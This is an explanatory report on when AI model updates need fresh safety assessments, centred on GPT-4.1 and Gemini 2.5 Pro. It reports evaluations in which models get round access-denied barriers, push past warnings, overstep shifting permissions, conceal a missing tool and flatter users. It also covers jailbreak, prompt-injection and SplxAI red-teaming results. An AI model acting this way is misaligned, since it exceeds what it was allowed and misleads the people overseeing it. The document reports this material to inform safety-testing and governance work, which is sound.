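# When an AI model update counts as a new model that needs a fresh safety assessment

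## What changes in an update, and what a safety assessment covers

Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, keep changing their models after release. Some changes come with a new version number and an announcement, while others are made under the old name, and users learn of them from the release notes or by noticing different answers. Before a major release, developers usually test a model for dangerous skills and bad behaviour and publish a report on the results. Company policies, voluntary promises to governments and some recent laws call for this work when a model is "new" or "substantially modified". They seldom specify how much a model must change before its developer has to test it again.

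### The layers of a deployed product

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. One very large training run supplies most of the model's knowledge. Post-training, the further training that follows, shapes its behaviour and often adds skills, and every round produces different weights. A snapshot is one fixed version of the weights, usually identified by a date. An alias is a lasting name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time, so a programmer who uses it gets whichever snapshot it points to that day. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user knew that "gpt-4o" pointed to the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" but wanted to know when it had started doing so.

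The developer builds the rest of the product around the weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Safety filters, often smaller models known as classifiers, screen requests and answers. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send email. A router passes each request to one of several models. The developer also sets the computing time per answer, meaning how long the model may reason and how many attempts it may run in parallel.

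One product name can cover several models and the software that chooses between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller versions that took over once a user hit a usage limit, and a router that chose which model would answer. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, such as users switching models by hand, so GPT-5 could change even while the models that wrote the answers stayed the same.

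In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes made after release by the layer they affect. Changes to the model layer alter the weights, either through post-training or through quantization, which stores the numbers less precisely to save money. The system layer includes prompts, filters, tools, routing and computing time. A thinner surface layer includes differences between the chatbot and the interface for programmers. They observe that current rules apply mainly to the weights, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

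A point release, an update that keeps the main version number, normally brings new weights and often new prompts and filters. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers one of these, GPT-5.2, which the company presented as the latest "model family" in the GPT-5 series, with largely the same safety measures as before. Some updates keep the full name, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026. A new feature may add tools or computing time without changing the weights. Developers tend to make urgent repairs wherever they can do so fastest. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version and edited its system prompt.

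Editing a prompt sounds trivial next to retraining, and OpenAI does say that prompts have a more limited effect than post-training. Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give some idea of how limited. OpenAI put several models to work in simulated offices full of ambiguous instructions, with and without a "confirmation policy", a text telling the model when to stop and ask the user. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases. With it, the rate was 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Replacing Sol with the newer GPT-6 Astra, still without the policy, brought the overall rate down to 3.4%. New weights did more, then, but a page of instructions more than halved the rate, and deleting that page would undo the gain without touching a single weight. (OpenAI built these cases to provoke mistakes, so none of the rates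 describes everyday use.)

### What developers test before a release

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the developer's published report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a fairly full example.

Part of the assessment covers dangerous capabilities, chiefly whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. In one biology test, OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked every true statement and no false ones. Astra got 55.8% right, compared with roughly 31% for a strong human expert. OpenAI also reports a score of 63.1% that counts refusals as correct, reasoning that a model may know what it declines to say. OpenAI bases its rating of a model partly on results like these, under its policy on severe risks,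 the Preparedness Framework. The rating determines how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI rated Astra "High" for biology and chemistry and "Critical", the level above, for cybersecurity.

Behaviour tests measure what a model does when nobody pushes it towards harm. OpenAI gave models office tasks in which they hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and counted how often they tried to get round it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Other behaviour tests check whether a model falsely reports that it has finished work, or gives unsafe replies to people in distress.

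A safety assessment also tests the safeguards. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a web page or an email. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 prompt injection attacks. An attacker given 15 tries per scenario succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

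OpenAI runs many of its tests on the bare model, without filters. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* card says this is to make sure the underlying behaviour meets the company's bar before any filter helps, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card adds that OpenAI expects fewer bad answers in the real product. This is a reasonable way to test a model, but if OpenAI later loosens a filter, the bare-model scores won't help assess that change, even though they will still be accurate.

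Most scores in a system card are meaningful only when compared with those of a baseline, which is an earlier version of the model. OpenAI warns that the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. OpenAI also updates the card itself, and logged six changes in the four weeks after the Astra launch. These included a correction to health scores that a faulty test set-up had distorted, and new appendices on two sibling models and an agent product.

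### Capability, propensity and affordance

Different updates move different things, and three terms help to keep them apart.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries or is pushed to. On a test of writing working attacks for recently disclosed software flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded up to 31.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol up to 5.5%. OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound, because better prompting, extra training or longer runs might bring out more capability.

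Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, such as flattering, refusing or deceiving. OpenAI gave models a question that called for a web search and disabled the search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in 77.8% of its final answers, compared with 1.6% for Astra. Both models are able to report that a tool isn't working, so the difference is one of propensity. Post-training can shift a propensity in either direction without adding a skill.

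Affordance is what a model's surroundings let it do through tools, permissions and computing time. At the end of September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, connections to apps such as email, and a time budget for long jobs. OpenAI reran several behaviour tests with simulated budgets from four minutes to a year. The extra time made little difference, and Astra pushed past warnings in 15% to 17% of runs across the range. But in a new test, where dots worked through a chain of tasks with shifting permissions, increasing the number of tasks in the middle from five to ten raised the share of runs with a moderate overstep from 8.6% to 19.7%, a trend that a test of single tasks would have missed. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

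Governments have drawn similar distinctions. In a May 2024 statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, ministers listed propensities, safeguards and "deployment contexts" alongside capabilities as grounds for judging risk.

### Three questions that people run together

An update raises three separate questions: whether the result is a new model, whether the developer must retest it, and whether the developer must publish the results. People often treat these as one question when they argue about updates, but a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

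Customers saw GPT-5 Pro as a separate option with its own name, but it was the GPT-5 reasoning model with more computing time, running several lines of thought in parallel. OpenAI said in the system card that it had not rerun its safety tests in that setting because it judged the existing results to be "strong proxies". By contrast, Dots involved no new model, but OpenAI tested the product afresh and published an appendix on it. Retesting can also be partial. OpenAI did not run the most demanding round of biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, a new model, because it had scored below an older model on the easier round.

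*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan, 2026) criticises the decision on Pro models, objecting that GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card and apparently no safety tests of its own, although it was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. The objection has some force because OpenAI itself expects longer runs to bring out more capability than its tests record. However, OpenAI already treated the GPT-5 reasoning model as High for biology, so a somewhat stronger setting would have needed the same safeguards unless it reached Critical. The proxy argument is therefore weakest when a model is just under a threshold. OpenAI appears to have moved towards this view. *GPT-5.5 System Card*, a secondhand summary by 4o4-ai, quotes the company as testing GPT-5.5 Pro separately where the extra computing "could materially impact the relevant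 risks".

### The cost of drawing the line badly

If the threshold for a new assessment is too loose, untested changes reach users, and even changes meant to improve safety need testing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a new safety method, and the fast model got better at handling requests for illicit help. It also did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though staff who read the sexual outputs judged them to be of low severity. OpenAI knew about both regressions because it had compared the two models.

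Requiring a fresh assessment for too many updates would delay safety fixes. While testing dots, attackers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios. If every wording change had required a full assessment, that fix would have had to wait for a lengthy process. Astra's full assessment included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to hold small safety fixes until the next big release.

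### The voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024

When critics accused developers of skipping safety reports in 2025, they leaned largely on two sets of promises. Neither was law.

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). They promised red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its flaws, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety evaluations, important limitations and results of adversarial testing. Commitments about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful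 than the current industry frontier".

Most of the terms in that scope are open to interpretation. The text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of the frontier but doesn't specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, almost every flagship model since then qualifies. If it means the day of release, a developer owes a report only when its model surpasses all others, and not for a cheaper model or a modest point release. The text also leaves "new" and "significant" undefined and sets no deadline for the reports. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted at the time that the commitments did not settle who would hold the companies accountable.

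The second set came out of the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had signed, and more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the document archive AGORA, reproduces the text. Signatories undertake to assess risks "before deploying that model or system" and throughout its life. They also promise to publish a general safety framework and to be open about how they carry it out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

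The Seoul commitments have a wider scope. They cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model doesn't have to surpass every other model to be included. They also use the word "system" and ask companies to consider the context of deployment and the strength of their safeguards, so they seem to cover prompts, filters and tools as well as weights. But they don't define when an updated model stops being "that model" and needs its own assessment, and they set no deadline for publishing the results for a particular release. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published its first safety report three weeks later, PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* could therefore argue only that the delay broke the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks first. OpenAI released GPT-4.1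 that April without a system card.

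## GPT-4.1: a release without a system card

GPT-4.1 was a substantial upgrade on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's launch announcement of 14 April 2025, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, it completed 54.6% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing reported faults in real software projects, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. It could read up to a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. OpenAI offered it and two smaller versions, mini and nano, only through the API, the interface that programmers use to build products on a model.

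When TechCrunch asked about the missing system card, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get its own card. No outside body had a say in OpenAI's decision.

A month later, on 14 May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users. Michelle Pokrass, who led post-training research at the company, explained in a post quoted by VentureBeat that OpenAI had meant to keep the model for programmers, but users asked for it. GPT-4.1 mini went to everyone, and free users were switched to it once they had used up their GPT-4o allowance. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision not to write a system card. On the same day, the company opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

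In the April announcement, OpenAI also gave three months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API, because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many key tasks at a much lower price. OpenAI had published a full system card for GPT-4.5 in February, so it was moving its customers to a model that lacked one.

### The "not a frontier model" argument

Taken together, the public explanations amount to an argument that GPT-4.1 carried no new risk that deserved a separate report. The reasons given were that it added no new modality (a kind of input or output, such as speech or images) and no new way of interacting with the model, and that it was less capable than o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model.

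The point about modality is correct, since GPT-4.1 works with text and images and GPT-4o already did. But modality is an odd thing to single out. GPT-4.1 can read roughly eight times as much at once, which changes what people can use it for and gives an attacker more room for hostile text, even though it isn't a new modality.

The interface was also old, but customers could now build more capable agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, behind it. OpenAI advertised the new models as "considerably more effective at powering agents". A company that swaps GPT-4.1 into an existing agent keeps the same interface and gets an agent that can do more before it fails. The ChatGPT release was in one respect more cautious than the April release, because ChatGPT kept its existing input limits, which VentureBeat reported ranged from 8,000 tokens for free users to 128,000 for Pro subscribers.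 The version released in April accepted a million tokens, and OpenAI published no safety results with it.

The argument depends mostly on comparing GPT-4.1 with o3, which OpenAI released two days later. When GPT-4.1 came out on 14 April, outsiders could compare it only with older models, and the results were mixed. In OpenAI's figures, it beat the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, where they scored 41.0% and 49.3%, but lost to both on another coding test, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. OpenAI presumably had most of its o3 results by then and could make the comparison privately, but nobody else could check it.

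For severe risks, the comparison with o3 is still a good argument. OpenAI reported in the o3 system card that neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini reached the "High" threshold in any area tracked by its Preparedness Framework, so a weaker model very probably did not either. This inference requires GPT-4.1 to be weaker than o3 in each of those areas, not just overall, but there is no sign that it outperformed o3 in any of them.

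The comparison is much less useful for judging behaviour. OpenAI credited part of o3's safety to its reasoning, which lets it think about the company's rules before it answers a doubtful request. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason this way, so it lacks that protection. It could be both less capable than o3 and easier to misuse.

The last step, from "no new risk" to "no report", fits badly with OpenAI's decision two months earlier to publish a system card for GPT-4.5. In that card, OpenAI (2025) reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models, and customers could read its reasons. GPT-4.5 also wasn't the company's best model at hard problems. It scored 36.7% on the mathematics test in the GPT-4.1 announcement, while o3-mini scored 87.3%. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model yet, and it is sensible to take extra caution after a jump in training scale, but OpenAI gave a different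 reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1.

### What OpenAI tested and what it published

The April statement was about publication, and it did not make clear whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 for safety and kept the results private or had done little testing.

OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* for 14 May that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini "went through standard safety evaluations" and pointed readers to the hub for details. It did not say when it ran the tests. The date matters because tests finished before 14 April would have informed the first release, while tests run in early May could only have informed the second.

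The meaning of "standard" is also unclear. Investing.com's report, *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), lists the hub's four kinds of test. They cover harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and the "instruction hierarchy", which is whether a model puts the instructions of the company running a product above those of the user. These tests measure how a model behaves, not whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. OpenAI described the hub's contents as "a subset" of its safety results, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. It may therefore have run dangerous-capability tests on GPT-4.1, but it published no results from any such tests at launch.

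The company's reply to another outlet suggests it may not have seen a need for such tests. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, later that April, a spokesperson pointed to a passage in the newly revised Preparedness Framework that focuses on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address. The spokesperson also cited the company's 2023 governance post, which has the same "current industry frontier" restriction as the White House commitments. OpenAI evidently took "current" to mean the day of release. If it meant July 2023, the promise would clearly have covered GPT-4.1.

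CyberScoop describes GPT-4.1 as the first model released since OpenAI announced its changes to testing, but OpenAI calls o3 its first launch under the second version of its framework. If OpenAI is right, its spokesperson defended GPT-4.1 by appealing to a revised framework that did not yet apply when the model came out.

### The critics' case

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the revision dropped OpenAI's earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training. In a post that CyberScoop quoted, he allowed that people could disagree about whether such testing is needed, and he thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he thought OpenAI should have been clearer that it was backing away from this one.

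This criticism is modest but hard to answer. If GPT-4.1 came out before the revision took effect, the old promise was still in force at launch. Whether that promise covered GPT-4.1 depends on whether it was a fine-tuned model. CyberScoop groups it with fine-tuned models, while OpenAI's announcement presents "a new series of GPT models". A company invites this criticism when it markets a model as new but treats it as a lesser variation when the safety report is due, even if each description is defensible.

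Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security company SplxAI, argued that OpenAI had compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o throughout, that GPT-4o was OpenAI's most popular model among businesses, and that many of those businesses would naturally upgrade. On this view, it hardly matters that o3 was stronger, because a business moving from GPT-4o needs to know how GPT-4.1 differs from the model it already uses.

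Much of the dispute is about what a system card is for. If its purpose is to warn the public about a possible catastrophe, OpenAI had a fair case for skipping it, though it could have made that case in a page or two with the relevant scores. But if a card is also meant to inform customers about how a product behaves, a model's being behind the frontier doesn't justify skipping it.

### SplxAI's comparison with GPT-4o

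SplxAI ran its own tests within weeks of the release. The company sells red-teaming services for AI products, so it had a commercial interest in finding that a popular new model needed more red-teaming. It did describe its method in some detail.

The researchers built a chatbot that played a financial adviser. Its system prompt included 11 "core security directives" against things like leaking data, making up facts and producing harmful content. They had already used this prompt with GPT-4o. When they gave it to GPT-4.1 and ran more than 1,000 simulated test cases, the new model was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

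OpenAI had warned customers that GPT-4.1 took instructions more literally and needed more explicit prompts. SplxAI added the company's recommended wording to the old prompt, but this didn't fix the problem, and in some cases errors rose. Results improved only when the team wrote a new prompt from scratch, following OpenAI's guidance. Jurinčić told CyberScoop that writing it took four to five hours. The new prompt was just under 1,400 words long, with more than 1,000 of them on security.

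The "three times" figure therefore describes a new model working under instructions written for an old one, not the general difference in safety between the two. It also combines harmless failures, such as a finance bot chatting about something else, with more serious ones. Without the underlying rates, it is hard to know how often either model failed. But many businesses upgrade in a similar way, by changing the model's name in their code and leaving the prompt alone, and they did get weaker protection, whatever the cause.

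A system card would perhaps have warned them only in part, because OpenAI tests its models with its own prompts and can't try every customer's. A section comparing how well GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o followed an operator's instructions would have been a useful hint, and a figure of this kind later appeared on the hub. According to VentureBeat, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, so it seems to have followed the user in a fair number of cases.

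### The figures on the hub

VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongREJECT, an academic test that combines forbidden requests with known attack techniques. A higher score is safer on both tests.

The scoring explains much of the gap. OpenAI's measure for StrongREJECT, described in the GPT-4.5 card, counts only the most effective tenth of the attack techniques for each request. A score of 0.23 therefore means that GPT-4.1 held up poorly against the attacks that suited each request best, which a determined attacker would look for, not that 77% of all attacks worked. VentureBeat took the 0.96 as a sign of robust safety "under typical use", which seems generous, since typical users don't write jailbreaks. The safer reading is that GPT-4.1 resisted the human-written attacks in OpenAI's collection.

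GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on the standard set of harmful requests without jailbreaks and 0.86 on a harder set. The first score is not very informative. By August 2025, OpenAI considered its standard test of this kind relatively saturated, meaning its models scored too close to the top for the test to separate them well.

GPT-4o mini and o3 both did better than GPT-4.1 on StrongREJECT, so a model can be less capable than o3 and also less resistant to attack. Customers could have learned about this weakness from a short system card in April, but not from the capability ranking that OpenAI used to excuse the missing report.

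The scores aren't enough to judge whether releasing the model was reckless. They don't cover biology or hacking, where a jailbreak matters most if the model can give dangerous help, though o3's ratings suggest that GPT-4.1 could give relatively little. They also don't show what OpenAI knew on 14 April. The case for publishing the scores earlier still holds, because programmers had been building on GPT-4.1 for a month before they could look them up.

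### Cards, addenda and release notes since GPT-4.1

OpenAI has since published safety documents for models that were not its best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a fast everyday model released after the stronger GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the cheap model, Luna, alongside the flagship, Sol. A separate card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), covered the limited trial two weeks earlier. One likely reason is that OpenAI now rates even some of its small models High for biology and cybersecurity, so a model can be less capable than the flagship and still reach the threshold.

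OpenAI has been less consistent in documenting changes to models that keep the same name. It updated GPT-5's handling of people in distress on 3 October 2025 and 24 days later published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For several updates to tone and style, it published only a release note. Its newest documents appear on its *Deployment safety* site, but the front page lists only the latest eight, so an update's absence from that page doesn't show that it has no safety document.

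| Release | What changed | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, June 2025 | o3 set to think for longer | None of its own; OpenAI pointed to the o3 card |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | Responses to distress | Addendum, 24 days later |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | New model family | Update to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, updates of February and March 2026 | Tone and phrasing | Release notes, no card mentioned |
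| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | New model | Full card |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Probably GPT-5.4 Thinking with more computing time | None of its own |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May 2026 | New model | Full card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, update of 28 May 2026 | Described as style and quality | Release note; scores followed in August |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | New versions under the same names | Card with capability tests |
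| GPT-6.1 Terra, autumn 2026 | New model | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October 2026 | New version under the same name | Addendum |

The Pro models are the clearest remaining case of OpenAI arguing that an existing system card is enough. When o3-pro came out, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model "isn't the only thing that matters". He added that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so.

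OpenAI didn't always rely on the proxy. It ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro because the underlying model was near the High threshold, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. The essay's own evidence came from one of its authors, who meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Thinking but accidentally ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro, spending $6,000 of a colleague's computing budget. The scores were noticeably higher, which is evidence against treating the ordinary setting as a proxy but doesn't show that the Pro setting was dangerous.

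Updates to a model's style deserve more scrutiny than their descriptions suggest. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

The May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant brought large safety improvements that OpenAI did not mention in its release note. The note, dated 28 May, described answers that were easier to read, more natural and less crowded with bullet points. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published safety scores for the updated version as a comparison column in the August card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). On deliberately hard prompts about sexual content involving minors, the share of acceptable answers had risen from 0.829 to 0.991 with the update. For gore, it had risen from 0.604 to 0.797. A deterioration of the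 same size could also have gone unmentioned.

The August card covers an update that kept the old model names. OpenAI gave ChatGPT new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while its coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July versions. For a time, two models were both called GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to distinguish them by month. It tested the new versions for dangerous capabilities and gave them the same ratings as before. It also disclosed a statistically significant decline on simulated conversations about self-harm, where the new Sol scored 0.901, compared with 0.967 for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. Trials with real users had shown no such increase in bad answers, and OpenAI committed to finding out why the results differed.

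## Gemini 2.5 Pro: whether an "experimental" release needs a safety report

Google said it had not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was "experimental". It could hardly have argued that the model was not at the frontier, as OpenAI did to defend the missing GPT-4.1 card. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before GPT-4.1 as its most capable model, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

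### The sequence of releases and documents

The public got free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, the activist group that led the campaign against Google. That date fits Google's name for the snapshot, "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25". Google published no safety results with the release. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The next day, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental.

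Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was about six pages long and reported capability scores and five automated safety measures. For example, the model's rate of content policy violations was 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's on text and 4.2 points lower on images. Google also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, among the work it had done before release. It gave no results from them and said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

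Those results probably appeared in an update that PauseAI dates to 28 April. They were certainly public by 9 May, when Google issued another revision of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and corrected some of the figures. The model had reached none of Google's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But it had passed the early-warning threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, and was speeding up its safeguards. By then, the public had been using the model for at least a month.

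Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro "generally available", its label for a finished product, on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The long-promised technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), uses data from 16 June and was in circulation by 18 June. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the latest revision of the card to 27 June. Fortune later described the longer report as arriving in late June, months after the full version. Most of the dispute is about which release date to measure from. Fortune's description is too harsh if "full version" means the generally available one, since the report came out at about the same time. It is roughly right if the delay is measured from March, when people could first use the model.

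### One name, several snapshots

Google tied its safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the release label. It published none for the experimental release, a short model card for the preview, and a detailed technical report at general availability. Google promised one such report per model family.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it changed the label from "experimental" to "preview", although the model itself had not changed. By 16 April Google was calling it a "preview", including in the card's title, but it had run the card's capability tests on the experimental snapshot of 25 March. In a footnote to the May revision, Google explained that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the one it now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

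Google needed the footnote because it had released a second "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", dated 6 May. For about three days, the published card's title matched the new snapshot, but its figures described the old one. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* dates a further preview to 5 June.

| Release in 2025 | Label | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental, then preview | Card on 16 April; dangerous-capability results by 9 May |
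| 6 May | Preview | Revised card on 9 May, with some tests repeated |
| 5 June | Preview | Too late for the 9 May card; technical report by 18 June |
| 17 June | Generally available | Technical report by 18 June; revised card on 27 June |

The 9 May card compares the March and May snapshots and shows what a routine update can do. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 70.4% to 75.6%. Most of the other capability scores fell slightly, including competition mathematics, from 86.7% to 83.0%, and one test of image understanding, from 69.4% to 65.6%. Most of the automated safety measures improved.

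Google repeated only some of the dangerous-capability tests on the May snapshot. The March snapshot had stayed below the warning thresholds for weapons, machine-learning research and deception, so Google skipped those tests, reasoning that the May snapshot was unlikely to reach a critical level in those areas. It reran part of the cybersecurity set, where the March snapshot had crossed the threshold. The May snapshot solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March snapshot. This is a reasonable way to limit testing, but outsiders can only check the reasoning if they can see the earlier results, which they could not see in the first half of April.

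A single report per family cannot serve the same purpose. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that the technical report gives details of the generally available 2.5 models. Anyone who had built a product on the March snapshot would therefore have waited twelve weeks for a full report, which would have covered the snapshot's successor. A family also has no fixed boundary, so a developer that decides where one ends also decides when the report is due. Google's April card introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the next iteration in the "Gemini 2.0 series", and the June report covers the 2.0 and 2.5 models together.

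Waiting also makes comparisons harder, because the tests change. Google revised its automated safety evaluations between April and May. Although the March snapshot had not changed, its measured improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8 on image prompts and from 12.6 points to 4.3 on following instructions safely. Google warned that the new figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards, and it reported results for both snapshots under the new tests, which is the only way to make the comparison valid.

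### Google's defence and its critics

Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. On a literal reading it has a decent case, since neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones set a deadline. Critics also cited a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, which Google had agreed to follow in October 2023, but the passage they cited calls only for companies to "publicly report" what their systems can and cannot do. Google said it had tested the model before release, and it did later publish a report. Google also has a practical argument, because a long report on the March snapshot would have been out of date within six weeks.

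Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought the late model card and its missing results suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He said Google might instead have finished testing but now be withholding results until a model is available to all users. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project and Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy were also disappointed by how little the card contained, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025).

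Google's wording gives Bankston's suspicion some support but isn't conclusive. In the 2 April statement, the spokesperson named two kinds of pre-release test, "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Staff outside the development team carry out the second kind. The spokesperson did not mention the framework's tests for dangerous capabilities. Two weeks later, in the first card, Google listed those tests among the work "held prior to release". By 9 May it had dropped that phrase and moved the framework tests to a separate section, where it said its results for Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

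So Google may have released the model based partly on its predecessor's results and finished the new tests afterwards. Its framework allows this because Google sets the warning thresholds low enough to cover models developed before the next scheduled round of tests. But testing the previous model and leaving a margin gives the public a different assurance from testing the new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and in April the public couldn't tell which Google had done.

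Bankston also worried that "once per model family" might mean Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. This has largely not happened, at least with model cards. Google's index has separate cards for specialised versions such as Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Deep Think, a version for hard problems.

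### The lawmakers' letter and the UK AI Security Institute

In late August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter organised by PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests. Under the proposed definition, a model open to everyone would count as deployed even if Google labelled it experimental.

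The demand for names arose from Google's long silence about the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Google had given it earlier generations of Gemini, but did not answer when Fortune asked in April whether the institute had received 2.5 Pro. Google later added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in later documents up to June.

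In August a spokesperson told Fortune that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also told Time that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true. An outside test that begins after release may still lead to better safeguards, but it can't inform the decision to release.

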